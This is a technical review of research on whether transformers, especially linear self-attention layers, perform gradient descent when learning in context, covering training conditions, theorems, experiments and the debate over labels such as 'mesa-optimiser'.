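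During training the layer receives the teacher's estimates, but afterwards it receives its own, so errors could accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that these errors stay small, even with more steps than in training and with input covariances different from those in training. The proof requires that η times every eigenvalue of the covariance lies between 0 and 2, and not too close to either, which is the usual requirement for gradient descent to converge.

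The same techniques apply to looped transformers, which repeat a layer without outputting intermediate steps. Gatmiry and colleagues had earlier proved convergence, but with a loss bound worse than that of one gradient step. Huang and colleagues improve the bound enough to prove that looping has an advantage.

### From gradient descent to momentum

A later result goes beyond imitation. Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, first train a layer to imitate gradient descent, then continue with a different loss: the distance between each of the layer's own written estimates and the true w. After this second stage, the estimates closely follow the heavy-ball method,

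w_(t+1) = w_t − α_t ∇R(w_t) + β_t (w_t − w_(t−1))

which adds part of the previous change to every gradient step. No heavy-ball estimates occur in the training data.

With twice as many pairs as dimensions, the heavy-ball method with the best coefficients roughly halves the squared error at every step, whereas gradient descent with the teacher's step size of 0.5 eventually reduces it by only about 8% per step.

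The weights contain the gradient step in the same blocks as before. In addition, a block of W_PV copies earlier estimates, and a block of W_KQ acts on position codes to determine how much of each estimate to add. In the trained matrices, the W_KQ block has clear off-diagonal entries, which link different steps, and most of the unneeded entries are small. Without position codes, the layer could not tell its earlier estimates apart, and models without them performed like gradient descent even after both stages. Models with only the first stage also performed like gradient descent.

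The theorem of Cai and Cao compares estimates, not weights. Each estimate is a polynomial in S applied to w, and heavy-ball with the best coefficients produces the best polynomial of each degree. The trained layer uses one gradient coefficient for all steps, which fixes the leading coefficient of its polynomial. The other coefficients are adjustable because the layer can combine all earlier estimates freely. As the leading coefficient shrinks, the layer's estimate at step t + 1 approaches the heavy-ball estimate at step t. The layer's estimates can therefore agree with heavy-ball's even if it combines more than the two latest estimates, which are all that heavy-ball uses.

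The theorem's conditions are also far from practice. For a relative error of 10%, they require a dimension d on the order of 10¹², up to an unspecified constant, and the number of steps grows only as the fourth root of log d. The experiments are more convincing, because the trained layers closely matched a well-tuned heavy-ball method with 12 or 16 dimensions, 24 steps and small random starting weights, with no entries fixed.

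When Cai and Cao skipped the first stage and trained randomly initialised layers on the second loss alone, the gradients became infinite or undefined in every run, and smaller learning rates only delayed this. Training therefore needs to start close to gradient descent to reach the better algorithm.

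## Training data under which the weights depart from gradient descent

The theorems about single layers assume that task vectors are centred on zero, all prompts share one input covariance, test prompts are as long as training prompts, and the supply of tasks is unlimited. If one of these assumptions fails, a trained layer usually predicts worse. Sometimes its weights no longer match the gradient descent construction. In other cases the weights still match but a single gradient step is a poor method for the data, so higher prediction error alone is not enough to show that the weights have departed from the construction.

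### Task vectors with a nonzero mean

Suppose the task vectors scatter around a vector w̄ that is not zero. A learner should then start from w̄, and one preconditioned step from there predicts

w̄ᵀx_query + (w − w̄)ᵀS A x_query

Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, study this case. They factor the prediction of a single layer, in which the query does not attend to itself, as

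ŷ = (v + cw)ᵀ S (B + wbᵀ) x_query

With v = −cw̄, b = 0 and cB = A, this is the second term of the desired prediction. The layer subtracts the guess w̄ᵀx_i from every target, as in Proposition 1 of von Oswald and colleagues with W_0 = w̄ᵀ. But it can't add w̄ᵀx_query back, because the query's last slot contains zero here, whereas in Proposition 1 it contains the initial guess. No other weights can replace the missing term exactly, because every term in ŷ contains S. If all the inputs in the prompt are close to zero, the layer predicts nearly zero, while a step from w̄ predicts nearly w̄ᵀx_query.

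Ding and colleagues show that after any number of stacked hand-built layers, the query slot contains only the change from the starting model's prediction, so the initial guess still has to come from outside the layers.

The symmetry argument of Mahankali and colleagues for v = b = 0 also fails, because w and −w are no longer equally likely.

One example has n = d = 10, isotropic Gaussian inputs, no noise, and task vectors drawn from N(w̄, I) with w̄ = (1, …, 1). Among layers with c scaled to 1 and with v and b multiples of w̄, the lowest error occurs at about v = −0.54w̄ and b = 0.046w̄. B then scales the direction of w̄ by about 0.19 and directions orthogonal to it by about 0.43. The layer thus subtracts only about half of the mean. It also uses the b term, which multiplies bᵀx_query by the average squared output in the prompt. That average is always positive, so it can roughly substitute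 for the missing constant.

| Predictor | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 20 |
| Best plain step from zero | 10.5 |
| w̄ᵀx_query, ignoring the examples | 10 |
| Best preconditioned step from zero | 8.5 |
| Best single layer with v and b along w̄ | 7.7 |
| Best step from w̄ | 5.2 |

The trained weights should therefore differ from the construction in every block, and this difference improves the predictions. A layer that took a plain gradient descent step from zero would predict less accurately than one that used only the mean and ignored the prompt.

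Zhang, Wu and Bartlett prove a lower bound on the gap between the best single layer and the best step from w̄. For isotropic inputs and no noise, the bound is ‖w̄‖² times the larger of 2/(3(n + 1)) and d/(n + 1)². In the example, the bound is 0.83 and the calculated gap is about 2.4. For a fixed mean, the gap shrinks like 1/n because, with enough examples, a step from zero with A close to Λ⁻¹ recovers any task vector.

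### Three ways to supply the starting point

Zhang, Wu and Bartlett add a linear MLP after the attention layer, which multiplies each token by a further matrix. The following weights perform a step from w̄, where dots again mark entries without effect:

```
W_MLP = | ·    · |     W_PV = | −I  0 |     W_KQ = | A  · |
        | w̄ᵀ   1 |            |  0  1 |            | 0  · |
```

The attention layer changes the query token from (x_query, 0) to (x_query − SAx_query, wᵀSAx_query). The MLP then multiplies the first part by w̄ᵀ and adds the second, which gives the desired prediction. The block −I in W_PV, which had no effect in a single attention layer, now helps produce the term −SAx_query, and the residual connection supplies the missing w̄ᵀx_query.

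They also prove that every optimal model of this kind computes the same function. With the MLP matrix multiplied into W_PV, the weights that affect the prediction are unique up to the usual free scale if the inputs vary in every direction and the task vectors vary in at least two. The last row of that product is (−cw̄ᵀ, c), b is zero, and cB is the optimal preconditioner for the task vectors' covariance around their mean. This is the original construction with W_0 = w̄ᵀ. Their convergence proof for gradient flow covers training w̄ and A directly, but not training the separate attention and MLP matrices.

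In an experiment, they trained six-layer GPT-2 models with and without MLPs on noiseless problems with 20 dimensions and 40 pairs:

| Mean of the task vectors | Loss with MLPs | Loss without MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| (0, …, 0) | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| (10, …, 10) | 0.013 | 8.871 |

Predicting w̄ᵀx_query alone would give a loss of 20 in the last row, so the model without MLPs still learned a good deal about the mean. This model has several softmax layers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

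*The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a more direct fix, filling the query's empty slot with gᵀx_query, where g is a trainable vector. This restores the slot of Proposition 1, except that the initial guess is learned. After 5,000 steps of Adam on problems with ten dimensions and ten pairs, the layer's loss reached that of one gradient step from w̄. Its predictions and their sensitivities to the query also aligned closely with those of the gradient step.

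They prove only that g = w̄ with the hand-built weights is a point of zero gradient in the limit of long prompts, and conjecture that it is the global optimum. The result of Zhang, Wu and Bartlett implies that a step from w̄ is optimal at any prompt length, because both repairs compute the same family of functions:

gᵀx_query + (v + cw)ᵀS(B + wbᵀ)x_query

Xie and colleagues contrast their gradient step with the Newton step that the MLP model performs. For the isotropic inputs they study, the two steps differ only in size. The filled slot complicates a comparison of weights because the last column of W_KQ now multiplies gᵀx_query, so adding any matrix hgᵀ to B and subtracting h from that column leaves the predictions unchanged.

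Adding attention heads can lower the loss without changing the tokens, but Xie and colleagues prove that a layer gains nothing from more than d + 1 heads. In their experiments with a nonzero mean, the loss fell substantially up to 11 heads, then levelled off above the loss of a gradient descent step from w̄. The gap between the two losses grew roughly in proportion to ‖w̄‖².

A layer with d + 1 heads can come very close to the exact step, however. One head computes (w − w̄)ᵀSAx_query, and each of the other d heads multiplies one diagonal entry of S by w̄ᵀx_query/d. Together, these d heads contribute (tr S/d) · w̄ᵀx_query. For isotropic Gaussian inputs, tr S/d has mean 1 and variance 2/(nd), so the extra error is at most 2‖w̄‖²/(nd). In the example with ten dimensions and ten pairs, this construction brings the total error to about 5.4, compared with 5.2 for the exact step.

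One theorem of Xie and colleagues conflicts with this account. They claim that for infinitely long prompts and a nonzero mean, the gradient of the loss is never zero, whatever the weights. But with isotropic inputs and an infinitely long prompt, S is the identity, so a single head with v = b = 0 and cB = I predicts every answer exactly. The loss and its gradient are then zero, so the gap they measured arises from short prompts.

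Two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, also made smaller errors on a sentence-similarity task when they were given a rough estimate of the answer. This is weak evidence about the mechanism, because the estimate came from another model that had processed the same sentences, so it added information that any method could use.

### Input covariance that varies between prompts

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett extend their convergence theorem to prompts with different input covariances. Each prompt has its own diagonal covariance Λ_τ, with independent random entries, and its own Γ_τ. From suitable starting weights, gradient flow again reaches a global minimum with v = b = 0, where

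cB = (E[Γ_τΛ_τ²])⁻¹ E[Λ_τ²]

The weights still perform one preconditioned step, so they match the construction, but they use the same preconditioner for every prompt. For long prompts, it multiplies a direction whose variance λ changes from prompt to prompt by E[λ²]/E[λ³], whereas each prompt would need its own 1/λ.

If the variance is 1 in half of the prompts and 4 in the other half, the multiplier is 17/65, or about 0.26. The layer then estimates the coefficient at 1.05 times its true value in prompts with variance 4, but at only 0.26 times its true value in prompts with variance 1. The multiplier fits the high-variance prompts better because their errors contribute more to the loss.

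Zhang, Frei and Bartlett use variances from an exponential distribution with mean 1, for which the multiplier is 2/6. The layer's prediction, averaged over covariances, is then a third of the correct answer even for infinitely long prompts. The squared error that remains is

E[λ(1 − λ/3)²] = 1/3

per coordinate, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Since the multiplier is the same in every direction, the trained key-query block is a multiple of the identity. Its heat map looks like plain gradient descent, although almost every prompt needs a preconditioner.

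They also trained GPT-2 models in 20 dimensions. Models trained only on isotropic inputs still did well on inputs with random covariances at the original scale, but failed when the variances were four or nine times as large. Models trained on random covariances did better, but still did not match least squares at the largest scale. The larger softmax models could thus adapt somewhat to changes in covariance, which a single linear layer cannot do.

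### Larger inputs and mixed rules at test time

The same limitation appears if the inputs change only after training. Take the earlier example with w = (2, −1), x_query = (3, 1) and the correct answer 5. Doubling the three example inputs also doubles their outputs, while the query stays the same:

| Original pair | Doubled pair | Original y_i × score | Doubled y_i × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), 2 | (2, 0), 4 | 6 | 24 |
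| (1, 1), 1 | (2, 2), 2 | 4 | 16 |
| (0, 2), −2 | (0, 4), −4 | −4 | −16 |

Doubling the example pairs changes the prediction of a layer with η = 1 from 6/3 = 2 to 24/3 = 8. With the preconditioner that gave exactly 5 for the original prompt, the prediction becomes 20. Least squares still gives 5, because the doubled pairs fit the same w. In general, multiplying the example inputs by s at test time multiplies the prediction by s², as Zhang, Frei and Bartlett point out. A hand-built layer makes the same error, so the error is not evidence against a match in weights.

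Changes to the outputs are less harmful. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett show that if both training and test prompts are long, the trained layer approximates the best linear predictor for the test pairs, even if the outputs are noisy or depend nonlinearly on the inputs. Changing the query distribution is also harmless when the test prompt is long and its inputs have the same covariance as the training inputs.

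The best linear predictor may still be useless. Jin, Balasubramanian and Lai (2024), in *In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions*, study prompts in which each pair can follow a different one of K coefficient vectors. The best single vector is the average of the K vectors, weighted by how often each occurs. If half of the pairs follow β and the other half −β, that average is zero. The prediction from a gradient step then approaches zero as the prompt grows, although the pairs contain information about β. Jin and colleagues prove that a deeper transformer with nonlinear attention can recover β by alternating between assigning each pair to β or −β and updating its estimate.

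### Prompts of a different length

The regularizer in Γ depends on the length of the training prompts, which is called N here, and the layer keeps it when the test prompt has a different length M. For isotropic inputs, the trained step size is a = N/(N + d + 1), and the fraction of squared error that remains on a test prompt is

(1 − a)² + a²(d + 1)/M

In ten dimensions this gives:

| Training length N | M = 10 | M = 100 | M → ∞ |
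|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 30% | 27% |
| 100 | 90% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 108% | 10.8% | 0.01% |

A layer trained on prompts of ten pairs gains little from longer test prompts. Its estimate approaches aw instead of w, so 27% of the squared error remains however long the prompt is. A layer trained on prompts of 1,000 pairs is nearly exact on very long prompts, but on prompts of ten pairs it does worse than predicting zero, because its step is too large for such a noisy estimate of the gradient.

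For general covariances, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove that the excess error is of order 1/M + 1/N². The part that remains as M grows is at most (1 + 2d + d²κ) tr Λ/N², where κ is the condition number of Λ. In all these cases, the weights match what theory predicts for training length N. Checking them requires a comparison with a gradient step tuned for that length.

These calculations assume a layer that divides by the current prompt length. The layer of von Oswald and colleagues does not do this, so a test prompt twice as long as the training prompts roughly doubles the prediction.

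Zhang, Frei and Bartlett found that error rose sharply in their GPT-2 experiments when test prompts were longer than the training prompts. They suspect the model's positional encodings are the cause, because training never updates the encodings for positions beyond the training length. A linear self-attention layer without positional encodings doesn't have this problem.

### Too few training prompts

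With limited data, even the form of the trained weights can depart from gradient descent. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* and the November 2026 follow-up by Bai and Huang analyse this for layers with a fixed value matrix. Fixing this matrix makes the prediction linear in the d(d + 1) entries of B and b, so each training prompt gives one linear equation for them. When d = 10, there are 110 entries, so ten prompts leave at least 100 directions in weight space undetermined.

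Bai and Huang solve gradient flow for this model exactly. Along each eigenvector of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), the weights approach their final value exponentially, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. Without weight decay, the weights keep their random starting values in directions with eigenvalue zero. Weight decay shrinks these components to zero, but neither outcome brings them closer to the construction.

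The spin-glass paper compares heat maps for ten-dimensional inputs and prompts with 100 pairs. After training on 1,000 prompts, B was close to the identity and b close to zero. With only ten training prompts, the weights did not converge to this pattern.

A simple calculation describes the change between these cases when b stays at zero, B starts at zero, the inputs are isotropic and the prompts are very long. Training on P prompts then ends at the projection of the identity matrix onto the space spanned by the P matrices wx_queryᵀ. For P up to d², the diagonal entries of B average P/d², and the cosine similarity between B and the identity is about √(P/d²). In ten dimensions, the average diagonal entry is 0.1 and the cosine similarity 0.32 with ten prompts, rising to 0.5 and 0.71 with 50. From 100 prompts on, B equals the identity. The gradient descent pattern therefore gradually becomes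 clearer relative to the noise as P grows, in line with the smooth transition that the spin-glass paper reports.

For prompts of ordinary length, 100 training prompts are not enough for the trained weights to match those of gradient descent. A gradient step leaves some error even with ideal weights, and a layer that fits its training prompts exactly also fits these errors. Bai and Huang show that with b = 0 the Hessian's eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue approaches zero when P is close to d², so the layer learns some directions very slowly and small errors in the data cause large errors in the weights. At P = 4d² the smallest eigenvalue is a quarter of the average, and the problem is much milder.

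The same effect appears in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024), which derives exact error curves for large d when the number of training prompts grows like d². As prompts are added, the error on new tasks can fall, rise to a peak and fall again, a pattern called double descent. Adding prompts can therefore move the trained weights further from gradient descent. This also fits the mixed results that von Oswald and colleagues got with small fixed sets of tasks.

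With a fixed value matrix, the loss is a convex quadratic function of the weights, so it can't have separate local minima. The spin-glass paper nevertheless depicts training on few prompts as getting trapped in one of several local minima. Without weight decay, the loss instead has a flat valley of equally good solutions, and the starting weights determine where in the valley training ends.

### Too few different tasks

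A training set may also contain many prompts but few distinct task vectors. Lu and colleagues draw k task vectors once, reuse them across all training prompts, and test the layer on both these k tasks and new ones. When k is small, the layer does well on the training tasks and badly on new ones, which they call memorization. As k grows in proportion to d, the layer starts to generalize to new tasks. They report similar scaling in nonlinear transformers.

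The earlier formula for the best preconditioner, in which A is the task covariance Ψ times another matrix, shows how this memorization affects the weights. The formula still applies with unlimited prompts and v = b = 0, except that Ψ is now the average of wwᵀ over the training tasks. Suppose there are ten tasks in ten dimensions, consisting of five orthogonal vectors of squared length 10 and their negatives. With isotropic inputs, no noise and ten pairs per prompt, A multiplies the five task directions by 0.625 and all directions orthogonal to them by zero. This layer leaves 37.5% of the squared error on its training tasks and 79% on new isotropic tasks, where a layer trained on unlimited isotropic tasks leaves 52%.

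The layer memorizes which directions the tasks occupy and how strongly, rather than storing the ten tasks individually and selecting among them. Gaussian task vectors spread evenly over the same five-dimensional subspace would have the same Ψ and so produce the same weights.

For k random Gaussian tasks with k below d, Ψ has rank k and A has rank at most k. Once k reaches d, A has full rank, and for very long prompts it approaches Λ⁻¹. For short prompts, the uneven eigenvalues of Ψ still affect A. With 40 tasks in ten dimensions, these eigenvalues lie roughly between 0.25 and 2.25, so with isotropic inputs and ten pairs the multipliers in A range from about 0.2 to 0.65. Plain gradient descent would use 0.48 in every direction. An uneven heat map can therefore mean that the layer has learned the best preconditioner for its particular tasks.

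A finite set of random tasks also has a nonzero mean, with an expected squared length of d/k, so the best v and b are generally not zero. Lu and colleagues fix v at zero because their tasks have no preferred direction. This is true of the task distribution but not of a particular set of k task vectors, so their theory cannot show how v would depart from the construction.

More task vectors do not help if they all lie in the same subspace. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* studies task vectors drawn from several low-dimensional subspaces that share some directions. The trained layer generalizes to every task in the combined span, including mixtures that never occur in training, but not beyond it. This follows from the formula for A, because Ψ covers the combined span and does not encode which directions occurred together. For isotropic inputs and very long prompts,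 A is the projection onto that span, so a task vector at an angle φ to the span loses a fraction sin²φ of its squared length, which is 25% at 30 degrees.

The shared directions also affect the order of learning. If two eight-dimensional subspaces have four directions in common and each subspace is used in half of the prompts, the average squared coefficient in the paper's normalization is 1/8 along each shared direction and 1/16 along each of the other eight. From small starting weights, the layer learns the shared directions first and the others soon afterwards. A layer stopped in between would contain a preconditioner mainly for the four shared directions. If the tasks instead filled the same 12-dimensional span evenly, the average would be 1/12 along every direction. The layer would then start learning the shared directions more slowly, which is why the paper finds a shorter plateau with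 the two overlapping subspaces.

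## What a match in weights shows about the algorithm

Von Oswald and colleagues base their conclusion on three findings. The trained weights match the hand-built ones up to scale, the layer responds to changed inputs as gradient descent does, and applying the layer repeatedly with damping keeps lowering its loss. They call such models mesa-optimisers because they "learn models by gradient descent in their forward pass". They also hypothesise more broadly that in-context learning works this way in general in transformers trained to continue sequences, though they expected linear attention to explain only a limited part of it. Von Oswald later agreed in an Alignment Forum comment that the mechanistic claim is limited to attention-only transformers on the paper's simple problems.

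Researchers agree that the trained layer's predictions are close to those of a gradient step, but they disagree about whether the computation should be called "gradient descent" and whether we can infer anything about other models from the match.

### Few alternatives to a gradient step

A single LSA layer can compute only a narrow family of functions. For isotropic data, the best of these is a plain gradient step, so only the step size remains to be learned. Any training procedure that minimises the loss must therefore reach the construction, whether or not training generally tends to produce optimisers. Mahankali and colleagues proved that such a step is optimal even for some families of nonlinear targets, with a step size that depends on the family. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves suggest that gradient descent is the optimal update "given the limited capacity of a single layer".

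The match requires both an architecture that limits the layer to a narrow family of algorithms and a training loss that selects one member of that family. The architecture alone does not produce the match, since a random 10 × 10 Gaussian matrix has an average absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.08 with the identity, while the trained key-query block is close to 1.

A layer with only one good option can still take a gradient step, so this objection doesn't make the description false. But it weakens the inference from this layer to larger models, which have many more options. To show that training favors gradient descent, we would need a model that could implement a better method but learned gradient descent anyway. The deeper models instead learned methods with lower error than plain gradient descent. They learned the input transformation of GD++, adapted to the noise level when their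 weights allowed it, and approached the heavy-ball method when they could generate intermediate steps.

### One step from zero under other names

After one gradient step from zero, the coefficient vector is a multiple of g = (1/n) Σ y_i x_i. When the inputs have mean zero, g is the sample covariance between the inputs and the output. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* starts from this covariance description and derives the gradient step from it. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the resulting prediction as linear kernel regression.

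Von Oswald and colleagues concede that one step from zero is also kernel smoothing, a statistical method that predicts an output as a weighted sum of known outputs. A kernel function k(x_i, x_query) supplies the weights, and here it is the inner product. In the classic version, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, the weights are positive and add up to one:

ŷ = Σ y_i k(x_i, x_query) / Σ k(x_i, x_query)

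This version describes softmax attention better than linear attention. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) shows that training a softmax layer on in-context tasks amounts to learning the estimator's bandwidth, which determines how close an example must be to the query to affect the prediction.

In the earlier example with three pairs, the outputs are 2, 1 and −2, the scores are 3, 4 and 2, and the correct answer is 5. Dividing the weighted sum of the outputs by the sum of the scores gives 6/9, or about 0.67. No average of these outputs with positive weights can exceed 2, but a linear layer with the right preconditioner predicts exactly 5. The linear layer is therefore a kernel smoother only in the loose sense that it computes a weighted sum. Its weights can be negative, and they grow with the length of an input rather than its nearness to the query.

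The weights of a single layer also don't reveal which loss the step is supposed to reduce. Consider losses of the form

−yz + h(z)

where z = uᵀx is the prediction and h has slope zero at z = 0. At u = 0, every such loss has the gradient −yx. The squared error corresponds to h(z) = z²/2, apart from a term that does not depend on u. Setting h to zero gives a loss that only rewards correlation between predictions and outputs, and h(z) = ln cosh z penalises large predictions less than the squared error does. All three lead to the same first step. They differ only away from zero, so a layer with a nonzero starting model is more informative: it subtracts W_0x_i from y_i, which is the error signal of the squared loss.

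The layer does not compute a loss, but its step lowers the squared error on the prompt's examples. For isotropic Gaussian inputs with n = d = 10, the optimal step size of 0.476 leaves on average 28% of the squared error on those examples and 52% on the query. A smaller step of 0.37 would leave 22% on the examples but 55% on the query. Training therefore selects a step size that works well on new inputs, not the one that most reduces the loss whose gradient the layer follows.

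This makes "mesa-optimiser" a strained term for one layer. The definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires an internal search, but the layer produces a single coefficient vector and doesn't compare it with alternatives. A commenter in the same Alignment Forum discussion objected that the layer contains no general procedure for following gradients, so it could not be redirected to a different loss. Its weights encode the gradient formula for one particular loss.

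### Whether repetition settles the matter

Von Oswald and colleagues reply that the kernel-smoothing view is limited because it covers only one layer. In a stack, each layer changes the targets, and the next layer works with what remains unexplained. Repeated steps then minimise a squared error, which a single weighted sum need not do.

Comparing one layer with two rules out the simplest alternative, in which the second layer merely repeats the first layer's correlation of the original inputs and outputs. Two layers could then do no better than one, and in a large isotropic problem with n = d they would leave half of the squared error. Two steps that each correct the remaining errors leave a third.

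Stacking layers does not distinguish gradient descent from repeated kernel smoothing, because smoothing the remaining errors and adding the result to the prediction is the same arithmetic as taking another gradient step. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) describes later work by Cheng and colleagues that extends this to nonlinear kernels. In that work, a layer takes a gradient step on the prediction function itself, and the step is a sum of errors weighted by the kernel.

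Repeating a layer that was trained to be applied only once is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the result depends on how the researchers read out the prediction. Von Oswald and colleagues take minus the last entry of the query token, so training learns the sign that also reduces the context targets to errors. If they had taken the last entry itself, training would have learned the opposite sign, which gives the same predictions after one application but moves the context targets the wrong way.

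For a prompt with S = I and a step size of ½, the predictions as multiples of the correct answer are:

| Applications | Prediction is minus the last entry | Prediction is the last entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 4.06 |

The layer in the last column makes the same one-step predictions as gradient descent but moves away from the solution when applied repeatedly. One-step training does not favor either version. Models trained with several layers provide better evidence about the algorithm, because their training loss depends on how the earlier layers change the context targets.

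*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* reports a revealing experiment on layers whose designers did program an inner optimisation. While reading a sequence, each layer updates a small network by gradient descent so that it maps keys to values. The researchers reversed the sign of these updates and retrained the models from scratch, so that the inner loop performed gradient ascent:

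| Measure | Descent | Ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Language model perplexity (lower is better) | 16.43 | 16.19 |
| Image classification accuracy | 79.34% | 79.61% |
| Quality of synthesised views, in decibels | 25.94 | 25.85 |

The surrounding weights can absorb the change of sign, much as they can in a single LSA layer. In another test, the researchers gave trained models extra inner steps at inference. The inner loss usually fell, but performance on the task got worse. So even gradient descent deliberately written into a layer may not serve to minimise its stated loss.

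The regression layer of von Oswald and colleagues does better on the second test, since its error on queries fell steadily over 50 damped applications.

No observation of a single layer with fixed weights can distinguish gradient descent from a one-off correlation, because both descriptions specify the same function. They lead to different predictions only when the model changes. If the model is doing gradient descent on a squared loss, further layers should act on the remaining errors, and editing those errors inside the model should change the next update in proportion. By contrast, a one-off correlation has no such errors to edit. The architecture of an LSA stack ensures much of this behavior, so the test would be more informative in models that could also learn something else.

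### Preconditioners and the limits of the label

The weights usually match a preconditioned step. There is a good argument that this still counts as gradient descent if the preconditioner A is fixed and symmetric with positive eigenvalues, because replacing every input x by A^(1/2)x and taking a plain step of size 1 gives the same predictions as using A on the original inputs. Γ⁻¹ is a preconditioner of this kind, so the optimal layer performs plain gradient descent in rescaled coordinates. The rotating preconditioner in *Context Collapse* meets the weaker condition that a sufficiently small step lowers the loss, because its skew-symmetric part only adds movement perpendicular to the gradient.

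However, the label "preconditioned gradient descent" is uninformative if A can differ for every prompt. For noiseless data, g = Sw, so gᵀw = wᵀSw, which is positive unless all outputs are zero. When it is positive, some symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues maps g exactly to w, so the correct answer would count as one preconditioned gradient step no matter how a model found it. The claim about a single LSA layer avoids this problem because its A is the same for all prompts, and GD++ avoids it because a simple formula determines how its preconditioner depends on the inputs.

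The values in A are not evidence for optimisation either. Deriving Γ⁻¹ meant finding the matrix that best estimates w from g, averaged over prompts. This is an ordinary regression problem that does not involve the loss within a prompt. Someone who regarded the layer as a covariance estimator with suitable shrinkage would predict the same entries.

Leaving the loss open empties the label in a similar way. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that one can express the effect of a prompt on a transformer block as a change to the weights of its feed-forward network. As the prompt grows, this change develops like a sequence of gradient steps. The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network. They point out that any sequence of additive updates G_i has this form, since one can define the loss at each step as

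L_i(W) = −trace(G_iᵀW)/h

where h is the step size. The label therefore needs a loss specified in advance, as Ren and Liu also objected. The hand-built weights have one, and Dherin and colleagues recover the least-squares gradient from their identity when they choose similar weights for linear attention.

### Early comparisons with pretrained language models

Two papers from 2023 tested versions of the broader hypothesis, which concerns models trained on text. Shen and colleagues compared the hand-built weights with those of LLaMA-7B. With 4,096 dimensions each for inputs and outputs, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed W_K and W_Q would be zero, as would about 75% of those in W_V. LLaMA-7B's matrices had far fewer entries near zero.

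This comparison is weaker than the percentages make it look, because the number of zeros in W_K and W_Q depends on the choice of coordinates. In the ten-dimensional construction, 92% of each matrix's entries are zero. Rotating all key and query vectors together can reduce this to 9% without changing any predictions. Rank is a better measure because rotations don't change it. Each head of LLaMA-7B has 128-dimensional keys, so no head could take a plain gradient step in 4,096 dimensions, though all 32 heads together might.

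Shen and colleagues also objected that P = (η/n) · identity depends on the number of examples, n, and becomes infinite when there are none. This is a problem for a layer that must handle prompts of different lengths, but a layer that averages over its context does not need the 1/n factor. They also found that GPT-J's weights kept changing during a stretch of training when its in-context accuracy stayed about the same. Many different weights give the same predictions, so the algorithm could still have been stable.

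The behavioural results from Shen and colleagues are harder to dismiss. They gave LLaMA-7B eight examples in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied much more across orders than those of a model fine-tuned on the same examples. Full-batch gradient descent does not depend on order. Deutch and colleagues replied that gradient descent does depend on order when it uses one example at a time. The hand-built layers also become order-dependent when they are stacked under a causal mask. But Shen and colleagues had also tested sequential fine-tuning, and found that it was less sensitive to order than in-context learning.

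Shen and colleagues also compared predictions and found that fine-tuning the whole model, or only W_V in one layer, raised the probabilities of different words than in-context learning did. But these experiments changed the language model's weights, whereas the construction updates a small linear model that exists only in the forward pass. Shen and colleagues acknowledged that they could not search all possible sub-models.

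Deutch and colleagues made this distinction explicit. Their target was a claim by Dai and colleagues (2023) that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning of the transformer itself. They re-examined it with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, measuring whether examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on those examples changed the model's internal states in similar directions. Their control was a network with random weights, which cannot have learned to optimise anything. Averaged over the five datasets in their comparison, the cosine similarities were:

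| Quantity compared | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attention outputs | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Change in attention scores | 0.22 | 0.15 |

For attention outputs, training made no difference on average. For attention scores, the trained model scored somewhat higher, mostly because of one dataset. The original measure also had a flaw. It normalised the states before subtracting them, so two unrelated random changes could score 0.25.

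Their own variant of fine-tuning updated each layer without information from later layers, as a forward pass must. This raised the average similarities over six datasets from 0.10 to 0.17 and from 0.27 to 0.34, which are still low. They concluded that the evidence did not support the strong claim about fine-tuning, but that a weaker correspondence might hold. Their results do not contradict the weight match in LSA layers, because that match concerns gradients of a shallow model.

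### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

According to *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), it is still unclear whether results from simplified models transfer to standard transformers, because the architectures differ and a model that can express an algorithm may not learn it.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), two of whom had worked on the paper by Shen and colleagues, repeated the comparison in *IA2* with newer models from the Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 families. Fine-tuning and in-context learning on the same examples again produced different internal activations, especially in the middle layers. They then trained models to reproduce the in-context activations before ordinary fine-tuning. With four examples of a sentiment task, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 65% to 90%, compared with 85% for in-context learning. A change in weights can thus reproduce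 much of what a prompt does, but ordinary fine-tuning alone did not produce that change.

Dherin and colleagues obtained a more favourable result in transformers trained on linear regression. They compared the weight changes implied by the prompt with those from fine-tuning the feed-forward weights on the same examples. Both changes pointed in similar directions and reduced the test loss at similar rates. Their models had been trained on the same task as the one in the prompt, so the contrast with Mishra and colleagues' result fits the old objection that such models are a poor guide to language models.

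*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) tested for error-driven updates in Llama models by editing their internal states. The test used the tendency to repeat a recent sentence structure, such as "gave a book to her" instead of "gave her a book". Earlier work had found that this tendency is stronger when the structure is unusual for the verb, as expected if the model learned from its prediction errors.

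The researchers extracted vectors that summarise the effect of such sentences and added them to the model's hidden states while it processed new sentences. Editing the verb's usual preference in these vectors changed the model's choices as predicted. The vectors also contained information about the prediction error, but the model did not use it to produce its output. The vectors may not capture the whole in-context computation, so an error-driven update could still occur elsewhere in the model.
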